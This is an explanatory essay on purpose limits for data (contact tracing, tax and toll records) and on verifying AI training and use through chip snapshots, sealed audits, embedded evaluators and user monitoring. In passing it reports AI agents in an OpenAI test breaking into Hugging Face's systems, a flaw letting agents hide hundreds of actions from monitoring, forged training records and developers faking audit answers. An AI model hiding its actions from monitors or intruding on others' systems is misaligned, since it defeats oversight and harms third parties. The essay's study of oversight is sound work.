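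## Purpose limits in law: contact tracing and tax records

A log can show that an official looked at someone's data, but not whether the official was entitled to. That often depends on why an agency collected the data, because purpose limitation restricts the data's use to that purpose. Governments often promise such a limit when they want people to hand over sensitive information.

### The European rule and its exceptions

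The best-known legal purpose limit is in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. It requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process the data later in ways incompatible with those purposes. It also requires data minimisation, which means collecting only the data necessary for the purpose.

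Under data minimisation, a gym that admits only adults should record that it checked a member's age, not the member's date of birth. If it does record the date, purpose limitation forbids it from selling the date to an insurer. A new owner might sell the date anyway, but couldn't if the gym had never recorded it.

Deciding whether a new use is compatible with the old one takes judgement. The regulation requires organisations to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are, and how the new use could affect the people concerned. A shop could probably use a delivery address to send a safety recall. Morgan Lewis' *The eData Guide to GDPR* gives the harder example of a city that wants grocery shops' customer records so it can encourage some shoppers to eat better.

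Even an incompatible use can be lawful. Data Protection Hub's *Principles Relating to Processing* lists three exceptions: the person consents, a statute authorises the use, or the purpose is archiving, research or statistics. The exception for statutes matters most for monitoring. Such a law must be necessary and proportionate to an aim such as national security or the prosecution of crime, and courts can strike it down if it is not. But a parliament can pass the law after people have handed over their data, so purpose limitation restrains companies and officials much more than it restrains legislators.

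### What Singapore promised

Singapore launched the contact-tracing app TraceTogether in March 2020 and later offered a small wearable token that did the same job. The country's data protection law does not apply to government agencies, so the limit on the data rested on ministers' assurances. The system worked as follows:

1. A user registered a phone number with the health ministry. The ministry's server sent the phone a supply of temporary codes, and only the ministry held the key that linked a code to a person.
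2. Phones that came near each other swapped codes by Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal. Each phone kept the codes it received for 25 days.
3. If the user tested positive, health officials asked for the stored codes, and the user uploaded them.
4. The ministry used its key to turn the codes into phone numbers, and its staff rang the people who had been close to the user for long enough to catch the virus.

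The record of encounters stayed on the phone until the user uploaded it, which limited access to it. But the ministry's key could identify a suspect's contacts as easily as a patient's, and a detective only had to obtain the suspect's codes to use it.

On 4 January 2021 a junior home affairs minister told parliament that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let police obtain any data, including TraceTogether data, for a criminal investigation (Tan 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*). Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of TraceTogether, had earlier assured the public that the data were solely for contact tracing. He then admitted that he "had not thought of the CPC", according to Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* Police had already used the data in a murder investigation, according to Bloomberg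 News' *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021).

Widening the system had required no rule change, because an older, more general power already overrode the promise. On 8 January, the government acknowledged its error and promised legislation in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), published by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Parliament passed the law on 2 February, a day after the government introduced it. According to Smart Nation Singapore's *Key Legislative Amendments in COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*, the law allows the data to be used only for contact tracing and for investigating or prosecuting seven categories of serious offence, including murder, rape and drug trafficking. Malay Mail (2021) reported that investigators who needed the data would ask users to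 surrender their token or submit the data with a PIN.

The statute gave the police less access to the data than the Criminal Procedure Code had allowed, but more than users had agreed to when they joined. By then almost 80 per cent of residents were using the system. In an opposition speech, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, Lim (2021) argued that ministers could have avoided the furore by being clear from the start. The government kept its later promise to delete the data after the pandemic, announcing in February 2023 that it had erased all identifiable records except those from the murder case.

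### Matching on the phone

Google and Apple released a different design, exposure notification, in May 2020. National health agencies built their own apps on top of it.

1. Each phone makes a new random key every day. From the key it calculates 144 codes, one for every ten minutes.
2. The phone broadcasts its current code and stores the codes it hears from other phones for two weeks.
3. A user who tests positive can choose to upload the last 14 daily keys. The health agency confirms the test, so that pranksters cannot cause false alarms.
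4. A server sends the uploaded keys to every phone that uses the app.
5. Each phone recalculates the codes from those keys and looks for them among the codes it has heard. If it finds enough close contact, it warns its owner.

The server does not need a record of who met whom. If 10,000 people upload 14 keys each on the same day, at 16 bytes a key, the file is only about 2.2 megabytes. Each phone expands the keys into some 20 million codes and compares them with its own list. Everyone downloads the same file, so requesting it reveals nothing about the user's contacts.

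A detective who demanded the server's records would get a list of random numbers. A suspect's phone would contain codes from people nearby, but no agency would hold a key to identify those people. If the police had also seized a second phone, they could in principle use its daily keys to check whether the two phones had been near each other, but they could not produce a list of people they did not already suspect.

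### What health officials gave up

TraceTogether let contact tracers identify whom to call. They could then arrange a test, ask about symptoms and notice when several patients had attended the same event, such as a wedding. Exposure notification warned only the phone's owner, who could ignore the message. Health officials could count alerts through separate anonymous statistics, but they could not see the chain of infection or contact the people at risk.

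Google and Apple also controlled what the apps could do. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the app for England and Wales that would have asked infected users to upload a list of the venues they had visited. The companies were enforcing a privacy rule that the health service had accepted, and they were more independent of the government than most auditors. But they also overruled an elected government's health policy, and British voters could not remove them.

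The design still prevented infections. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers the app's use in England and Wales in the last three months of 2020, when it sent about 1.7 million alerts. The paper's two methods gave estimates of about 284,000 and 594,000 cases prevented. The estimates are this uncertain because nobody could observe how many people stayed at home in response to an alert.

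Australia's COVIDSafe app, which used TraceTogether's method, found only 17 contacts that human tracers had missed, so central records did not guarantee better results. This was not quite a fair test of the central design, because Australia had few infections to trace and Apple restricted background Bluetooth use for apps that did not use its own contact-tracing system.

### Tax addresses for immigration enforcement

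American tax records have had a legal purpose limit since 1976. Before then, presidents largely decided who could see tax returns, and Richard Nixon's White House tried to use them against political enemies. After the Watergate scandal, Congress passed Section 6103 of the tax code, which makes returns and related information confidential unless a statute permits disclosure.

One exception lets the IRS share limited information, including addresses, for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The request must be in writing and give the taxpayer's name and address, and the information may go only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case. The request must include an address even when the investigator is asking for one, which prevents an agency that has only a name from using the IRS as a national directory.

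In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agreed on a procedure for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to use this exception. The acting head of the IRS resigned over the agreement. ICE then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses in August, or 3.7 per cent of the number requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

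The IRS could not review that many requests by hand, so it wrote software. When ICE supplied a person's taxpayer number, the program compared the name and number with IRS records. It did not compare the address, and checked only that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, which might be a ZIP code. The IRS made about 90 per cent of the disclosures this way.

*The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined the results. The program had accepted entries such as "failed to provide" followed by 11111. Yet when ICE gave no taxpayer number, the program could reject a genuine match because one record had "AVE" and the other had "AVE." with a full stop. The IRS estimated that ICE's request had incomplete or insufficient addresses for fewer than 5 per cent of the people whose addresses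 the IRS disclosed, or at most about 2,400 people. TIGTA also found that ICE had not fixed security weaknesses that the IRS had identified in 2023.

### What the courts decided

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | District court, Washington | Refused to block the agreement |
| 21 November 2025 | District court, Washington, in a second case | Barred the IRS from sharing more data except in strict compliance with Section 6103 |
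| 5 February 2026 | District court, Massachusetts | Barred ICE and DHS from using the data they had received |
| 24 February 2026 | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the refusal of May 2025 |
| 8 September 2026 | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the order of November 2025 |

The two appeal rulings are consistent. In February the judges considered only the written agreement and held that the law plainly allows the IRS to disclose addresses in response to a valid request. In September they considered what the IRS had done and found its procedure probably unlawful, because it did not require ICE to supply an address and did not restrict the data to people working on each case. The government had told the lower court that a single ICE employee received all the results.

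FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* quotes the judges' warning that officials who wilfully break the law face "steep civil and criminal consequences". But the February ruling had rejected the argument that Congress never meant the exception to cover mass requests. The law might therefore allow disclosures about a million people if ICE could supply a real address and name a responsible investigator for each of them.

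The government also appealed against the Massachusetts order. *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* (Manganis, 2026) reports that judges at a hearing on 7 October repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose almost anyone's tax returns. *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons to ICE* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) reports that DHS and ICE had meanwhile tried to buy taxpayer numbers from private companies, which critics called a way round the courts.

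The dispute also affects people's willingness to pay tax. The government had encouraged immigrants without legal status to file returns and promised them confidentiality, so they filed. FedScoop's *Federal judge blocks ICE from using IRS taxpayer data in enforcement* (2026) reports the Massachusetts judge's observation that noncitizens' returns bring in tens of billions of dollars. If immigrants stop filing, the government will still have the addresses they already gave it.

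### The order against information silos

The agreement followed a wider policy change. In March 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, to remove barriers to sharing data between federal agencies. The stated aim is reasonable, since separate databases can lead one agency to keep paying a person whom another knows to be dead. But some of those barriers also restrict each agency's data to its original purpose.

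An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so judges could still enforce Section 6103, but a president can remove limits that exist only in agencies' own rules. Bank reporting grew over decades through several acts of Congress, whereas ICE got the addresses from tax records within five months of the order, without any new law.

Inspectors may also struggle to find out who receives the data, and they cannot check the purpose of an exchange that the agency has lost track of. TIGTA's next report was *The IRS Cannot Readily Identify All Federal Tax Information Data-Sharing Agreements* (2026).

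### A limit that held in Germany

Germany has charged lorries for using motorways since 2005. Units in the lorries record their position by satellite, and cameras above the road check that drivers have paid. The records would be useful to detectives, but the law allows them to be used only for collecting tolls.

Before charging began, a judge in Gummersbach read the ban narrowly and ordered the seizure of toll data after a thief stole a container lorry fitted with a toll unit. According to a 2005 paper by the Bundestag's research service, legislators then added a sentence to close the gap, at the suggestion of the federal data protection commissioner. The addition prevented general police powers from overriding the ban, as one had overridden a minister's promise in Singapore.

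Politicians asked for the toll data again after serious crimes. Humanistische Union's *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden*, an interview with a civil liberties campaigner, followed one such demand, made after the murder of an 18-year-old student. The group's statement *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* records an interior minister's plan to lift the ban. Justice ministers argued over the same idea in 2017. According to the FDP's *Mautdaten* (2017), Herbert Mertin, who chaired their meeting, objected that politicians had sworn, when they introduced the toll, to use the data only for billing.

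The ban survived these attempts. In 2024 the operator's website, Toll Collect's *Data protection*, still described billing as the only use and said the law forbade sharing the data. A 2021 bill clarified how officials could use the records to recover unpaid tolls, impose fines and compile statistics, and Bundesrat (2025) covers data from a new smartphone app. These changes stay close to the original purpose. Legislators had accepted the toll system only on condition that the ban applied, so anyone who wanted to lift it had to publicly break a well-known agreement.

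### Data that officials may not use and data that nobody has

German toll records, American tax returns and TraceTogether's codes already existed when somebody wanted to use them for a new purpose. Whether they stayed protected depended on how the law was worded and whether people were willing to defend it. The Google–Apple system needed less of this protection because no agency held a list of contacts.

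In November 2021, police in the German city of Mainz were investigating a man's fatal fall after he left a restaurant. The local health office obtained other guests' details for the police from Luca, a check-in app, and police contacted 21 people as possible witnesses. The law allowed these details to be used only for tracing infections, and prosecutors later apologised. Germany's official warning app, which used the Google–Apple design, held no guest list that police could have obtained.

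A parliament can lift a ban on using data that an agency has already collected, which can expose years of past behaviour. If the data does not exist, a new law can only order its collection from then on. Google and Apple could have changed their software to report encounters to a central server, but the change would not have recovered records that phones had already deleted. Deleting data on a fixed schedule gives some of the same protection, because a later government can reach only what remains, but a sunset clause does not by itself erase the records.

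### When a fixed purpose blocks a good use

Many people would want the police to use a contact-tracing record if it could identify a murderer. Medical researchers also find valuable, unforeseen uses for old records, which is why the GDPR makes an exception for research. In these cases, minimisation can do more harm than a ban on reuse, because the records won't exist if a parliament later reconsiders.

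Legislators can sometimes permit a specific new use without removing the general limit. The US Social Security Administration keeps a full list of deaths, but for years the law did not let the Treasury check federal payments against it. Congress granted the Treasury access for three years from December 2023, without opening the list to every agency. The Treasury reported that it prevented or recovered more than $31 million in improper payments in the first five months.

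The German ban had a more serious drawback. Between 2008 and 2013 a lorry driver fired more than 700 shots at other vehicles on motorways and badly wounded a woman. Toll records might have helped the police find him sooner. Investigators instead put number-plate cameras on the stretches where he was active, compared the plates with the times and places of the shootings, and arrested him in June 2013. The cameras covered only certain roads for a limited time, but they also recorded cars, which did not have to pay the toll.

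## Verifying how AI systems are trained and used

Purpose limits protect people whose data somebody else holds, but with AI, the organisation under scrutiny also has secrets to protect. A government may want to know how a company trained a model, or whether the model would help someone make a weapon. The company may be willing to answer but not to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Two rival states that agreed to limit dangerous training would face the same difficulty, since each would want proof that the other was complying but would not let foreigners read its own code.

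*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* describes how the copy and bundling problems arise in AI governance. A company that publishes a model lets everyone examine it but can never take it back. Structured transparency could instead let researchers test a model they cannot copy, or let customers confirm they are using the version an auditor approved. Companies could also pool accident reports, with proof that each came from a genuine source. The need for such proof became clear when unverified screenshots of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, some faked, spread on Twitter.

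### Checking a training run

From outside a data centre, training a model for crime looks the same as training one for medicine. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for inspectors to tell the difference while the developer keeps its data and weights confidential:

1. Built-in software freezes each AI chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps this snapshot, and the inspectors need only its hash.
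2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer produces the matching transcript. The two sides check that this training would have produced those weights.
5. They then check the transcript against the agreed rule, such as a cap on total computation or a ban on certain data.

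The snapshots must be taken at random times, because a developer who knew the schedule could load innocent weights just beforehand. The design's confidentiality depends on step 4, when someone has to test the developer's secret recipe. Both sides must trust the equipment used for this test, which is the same difficulty as with the box that measures a warhead.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If 1 per cent of the chips took part in a forbidden run, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent. But a chip that records a snapshot every ten days on average has about a 5 per cent chance of recording nothing in a month, so inspectors need about 314 chips to have the same chance of finding evidence of the run.

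The number of chips inspectors must check depends heavily on the share of chips used in the forbidden run, but hardly at all on the size of the fleet. A run on 1,000 chips uses 1 per cent of a fleet of 100,000, but only 0.01 per cent of a fleet of 10 million, where inspectors would need to check about 30,000 chips. Shavit estimated the inspections needed in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> calculations within a month, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

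Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so a hidden data centre would defeat the method, just as an undeclared plant defeats nuclear accounting. Scientists also use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to recognise that it was training a model, so some chips would need exemptions. Shavit presented the design as a list of problems for others to solve, not as a system ready to build.

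### What it costs to prove a run

Step 4 is the hardest, because repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original. A 2021 method called proof-of-learning reduces the work by having the verifier repeat only a few short stretches of the training and check that each one ends close to the next saved version of the weights. The match cannot be exact, because different chips round numbers slightly differently.

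That tolerance left room for cheating. In 2023 Congyu Fang and colleagues showed that an attacker could fabricate a passable training record with little computation. The same year Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud added further checks. The developer commits in advance to the random choices that training will use, so it cannot pick convenient ones later. The verifier also tests whether each saved version does unusually well on the data it has just seen, as models briefly do. These checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning published by then, but they may not catch new ones.

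In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh removed the rounding differences and got identical results on three kinds of Nvidia chip. Their largest model had 117 million weights, whereas leading models have at least hundreds of billions.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid repeating any of the training, but it takes far more computation. Kaizen, a system that Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, proves that a developer trained a model correctly on data it has committed to. Anyone can check the finished proof in about 130 milliseconds. But for a model with 10 million weights, proving each training step took about 15 minutes, while an ordinary graphics chip completes the step itself in a fraction of a second. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. Newer methods may be faster, but they would need to improve enormously to cover a leading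 model, so repeating samples of the training is more realistic for now.

### Audits through a sealed channel

A rule about testing is easier to verify than a rule about training, because an outsider can question a finished model without knowing how the developer made it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials of software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets researchers do this remotely. A researcher submits a question as code, the owner approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer.

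The first trial grew out of the Christchurch Call, a coalition that governments and technology companies formed after the mosque attacks to fight extremist content. In 2023 outside researchers studied whether Dailymotion, a French video site, disproportionately recommended sexually suggestive videos. The company gave them invented data so they could write and test their code. It then reviewed the code and ran it on the real records, which the researchers never saw. They found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos.

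The second trial tested whether each side could keep its material secret from the other. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, wanted to test a model from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on biology questions. Both sides loaded their material into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that issues a certificate showing which code it ran. Anthropic could read the institute's code but not the questions, and the institute could not read the model's weights. After setup, the test took less than two hours. Hiding the questions also stops a developer from training its model to pass the test.

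This was a rehearsal, because the questions were public and so was the model, GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019. Beers and Toner conclude that developers can no longer use privacy, security or trade secrets as conclusive excuses for refusing access. That goes further than the second trial supports, since they also say the largest models will need significant engineering. In both trials the owner could reject any question. OpenMined has proposed ways to stop an owner from deleting records or substituting a different model, but has not yet supplied them.

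### How much an auditor needs to see

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested when a sealed channel is enough for an audit. They trained software auditors for three tasks and varied how much of the model each auditor could see, how many examples each auditor had, and how large each auditor was.

The first auditor estimated whether a model treated two groups of people differently. More examples helped a lot, but seeing inside the model hardly helped, because unfair treatment is visible in the answers. The second looked for cheating, in which a developer passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. An auditor that saw only the final answers did no better than chance, no matter how many answers it saw. Seeing the model's internal calculations improved its score, but the score was still far from perfect. Both experiments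 used tiny models.

The third auditor looked for lies in the replies of four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply.

| What the auditor could use | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 conversations and one internal layer | 0.92 |
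| 3,000 conversations and one internal layer | 0.98 |

A sealed channel therefore suits a narrow question about a model's behaviour, if the developer is honest about which model produces the answers. An auditor who suspects the developer of cheating needs deeper access. But even with full access and all the data, the lie detector's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies it had not been trained on.

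### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, wrote that testing a model only through its answers is like doing biology without a microscope. They preferred to send evaluators into the developer's offices but called this "currently unfeasible", though within two years the largest developers had promised to allow it.

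In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside inquiry, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, were limited to seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord with a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

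Control over publication soon became the main dispute. Amodei had said evaluators should publish "without editorial control". Reuters, citing people familiar with the talks, reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over reports. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over full reports.

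Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now work inside Anthropic under terms described in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an earlier summer pilot that OpenAI ran with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will keep six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

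| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Internal code, documents and some staff, under escort | A broad summary, without independently revealing what OpenAI removed |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one narrow review, of chemical and biological risks | Only what Anthropic approves |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can challenge in public |
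| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Embedded evaluation reverses the usual order of structured transparency by letting evaluators see a great deal and using contracts to limit what they may repeat. This broad access lets them find problems nobody had thought to ask about. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood discovered a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. But embedded evaluation brings back the recursive oversight problem, since somebody has to check the evaluators.

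Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing everything could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's team is cut off even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, and that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. Unlike banks, though, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own examiners.

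Redactions can also hide the evidence for a conclusion. In a project separate from the embedded team, METR reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details would have shown competitors how to speed up. At OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

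Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that access "based on what each evaluation needs" falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that one of the four, Goodfire, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes it more like a contractor than an auditor.

Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies create another conflict of interest. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. More than 200 researchers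 have signed an open letter in which evaluators object to such commercial ties.

Employees also have to feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for mishandling sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

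### Watching users for dangerous requests

Developers also monitor the people who use their models. A chatbot company can normally read the conversations on its servers, so its software can examine nearly all of them and show staff only the few it flags. How much staff see depends on the criteria for flagging.

Some of these searches are narrow. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added classifiers, programs that look for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In tests, an earlier version of the classifiers stopped more than 95 per cent of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. It also increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points.

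Other categories require much more judgement. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it sent conversations in which users planned to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who could close accounts and tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI did not refer people at risk of suicide to the police, to protect their privacy. That October it estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A small team could not review nearly that many cases each week.

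Developers can study broader patterns of use without reading individual conversations. Anthropic described a system for doing this, called Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar summaries. The system discards groups with too few users, and a model checks the descriptions of the remaining groups for private information before staff see them. If the minimum were 100 users, staff could learn that 5,000 people had asked for tax advice but would see nothing about a topic that only three had raised.

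Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam, although no single conversation broke the company's rules. Clio's minimum group size makes it unsuitable for finding a lone attacker, so developers still need to flag individuals. Its privacy protection also depends on models following their instructions, and has no mathematical guarantee like the one differential privacy provides.

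Outsiders can check very little of this monitoring. Developers publish accounts of misuse they have stopped, but they choose which cases to include. METR's team embedded at Anthropic cannot see customer data, so it cannot check whether reviewers opened the right conversations. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* recommends privacy tools that would let a company check a therapy app's answers without learning about any particular patient. An auditor could use similar tools to measure how often the monitor's flags were wrong.

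Courts can also obtain stored conversations for unrelated purposes. From May to September 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. The court later ordered the company to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

The categories that lead to human review or a report have grown. In September 2025 OpenAI began alerting parents when reviewers saw signs that a teenager was in acute distress. A larger change followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content but had not told the police because it saw no imminent threat. After the shooting it loosened its criteria for contacting police and told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under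 the new criteria.

The case for that change is strong, since an earlier report might have given the police a chance to intervene. But with looser criteria, the company will also send the police more private conversations from people who were writing fiction or venting anger, and nobody outside the company can count them.

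## Why some monitoring stayed narrow and some widened

Several of the ten cases contain more than one system, so the last column sometimes gives more than one outcome.

| Case | Coverage | What the operator learns | Who sets the rules or flag list | Who audits | What happened to the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead inspection | Declared warheads | Pass or fail | The governments involved | Each side tests the equipment | Never deployed |
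| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material, later related work and sites | Accounts, samples, what inspectors see | Member states by treaty, IAEA staff in practice | The IAEA's board | Grew by consent, then largely collapsed in Iran |
| DNA screening | Orders to participating suppliers | Which hazard an order matches | Screening organisations and governments | Little outside audit until NIST starts testing | Becoming compulsory for US grant holders; secret entries never tested |
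| Image scanning | Uploads and unencrypted messages | Apparent matches | Child-protection groups; companies, for terrorist content | Occasional outside reviewers | Server scanning grew; Apple's phone scanner never deployed |
| Access to encrypted data | Every user of a product | A suspect's data | Ministers and judges | Courts, partly in secret | Academic designs never deployed; British order still in court |
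| Bank reports | Nearly all bank customers | Names, payments, suspicions | Congress, the Treasury and each bank | GAO; agencies log their own searches | Grew |
| Section 702 | Foreign targets and people who write to them | Whole messages | Congress, a court and the agencies | The court, the Justice Department, PCLOB | Targets grew; recorded FBI searches for Americans fell |
| Transparency logs | Website certificates; surveillance orders | Every certificate; only that an order exists | Browser makers; courts | Anyone who reads the log | Certificate logs kept their purpose; warrant logs never deployed |
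| Contact tracing, tax and toll records | App users, taxpayers, lorries | Contacts, addresses, journeys | Legislators and ministers; Google and Apple | Courts and inspectors | TraceTogether and tax data widened; Google–Apple and German toll data stayed narrow |
| AI training and use | Training runs; users' conversations | Hashes and test results; flagged chats | Mostly the developers | Evaluators whom the developers choose | Training checks never deployed; reports to police grew |

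A design that nobody deployed cannot count as having stayed narrow, because nobody had a chance to widen it. This excludes most of the strongest cryptography, including the bubble test for warheads, Apple's photo scanner, the three academic designs for police access and the public log of sealed warrants. The Google–Apple system is the best example of a deployed design that stayed narrow, since health agencies ran it through a pandemic and never held a list of contacts that police could demand.

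### How one use makes the next one cheap

Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year complained of function creep, but none had analysed the concept. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Each change seems minor, but together they give the system a different purpose. In Singapore, detectives began using a disease-control tool to solve murders without any change to its codes or the ministry's key.

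In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz objects to treating such changes as exceptions. He argues that people build data systems to be reused, and that broad security powers can override promises about what the data will be used for. He also thinks a new use can do harm before it begins. When the UN's World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company with ties to intelligence agencies, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that their government would punish them as informants. The programme said Palantir had no access to aid recipients' personal data.

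In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) gives the clearest account of how one step leads to another. He defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make one you oppose. One of his examples is a proposal to put video cameras on street lamps to fight crime. Suppose 60 per cent of voters want cameras with face recognition, 20 per cent want cameras only if they lack it, and 20 per cent want no cameras. Among those who want cameras of either kind, 30 per cent think they cost too much.

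| Proposal | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| Install cameras with face recognition | 42% |
| Install plain cameras | 56% |
| Add face recognition to cameras already installed | 60% |

The first proposal fails because only 70 per cent of the 60 per cent will pay for it. Plain cameras pass with help from the voters who oppose face recognition. Once the government has bought the cameras, their cost is no longer an objection, and face recognition passes too (Volokh assumes that adding it is free). The people who wanted only plain cameras have helped to bring about the result they liked least, even though nobody has changed their mind.

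Volokh mentions that a constitutional barrier, or cameras deliberately made incompatible with face recognition, could stop this. The Google–Apple phones relied on a technical barrier, as the cameras would. Germany relied on a legal one by banning other uses of toll data, although an ordinary law is easier to repeal than a constitutional provision. Volokh adds that a firm limit can help a proposal pass, because people who fear the second step can then support the first. German legislators accepted the lorry toll on those terms.

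Monitoring that has widened can also narrow again when using it takes more effort. The FBI's recorded searches for Americans fell steeply once new software defaults and approval rules made each search harder to run.

### Precedents, failures and penalties

A first step can also change what people consider normal. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, people may infer from a law's existence that its rationale is probably sound, and then accept other proposals with the same rationale. In the EU, the detections that companies made under a temporary exemption have become a baseline, and the Council does not want a permanent law to fall below it.

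*Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a longer example from Sweden. A law from the early 1970s let the security service tap phones to prevent terrorism, but only the phones of foreigners whom Sweden wanted to deport as suspected terrorists and could not safely send home. It usually applied to three people a year at most. After the murder of the prime minister, Olof Palme, in 1986, one official committee refused to extend the power to Swedish citizens, and another rejected wider preventive surveillance a year later. In 2007, after the attacks on New York, Madrid and London, the government extended the power and cited the old law as evidence that the new one was not a significant departure.

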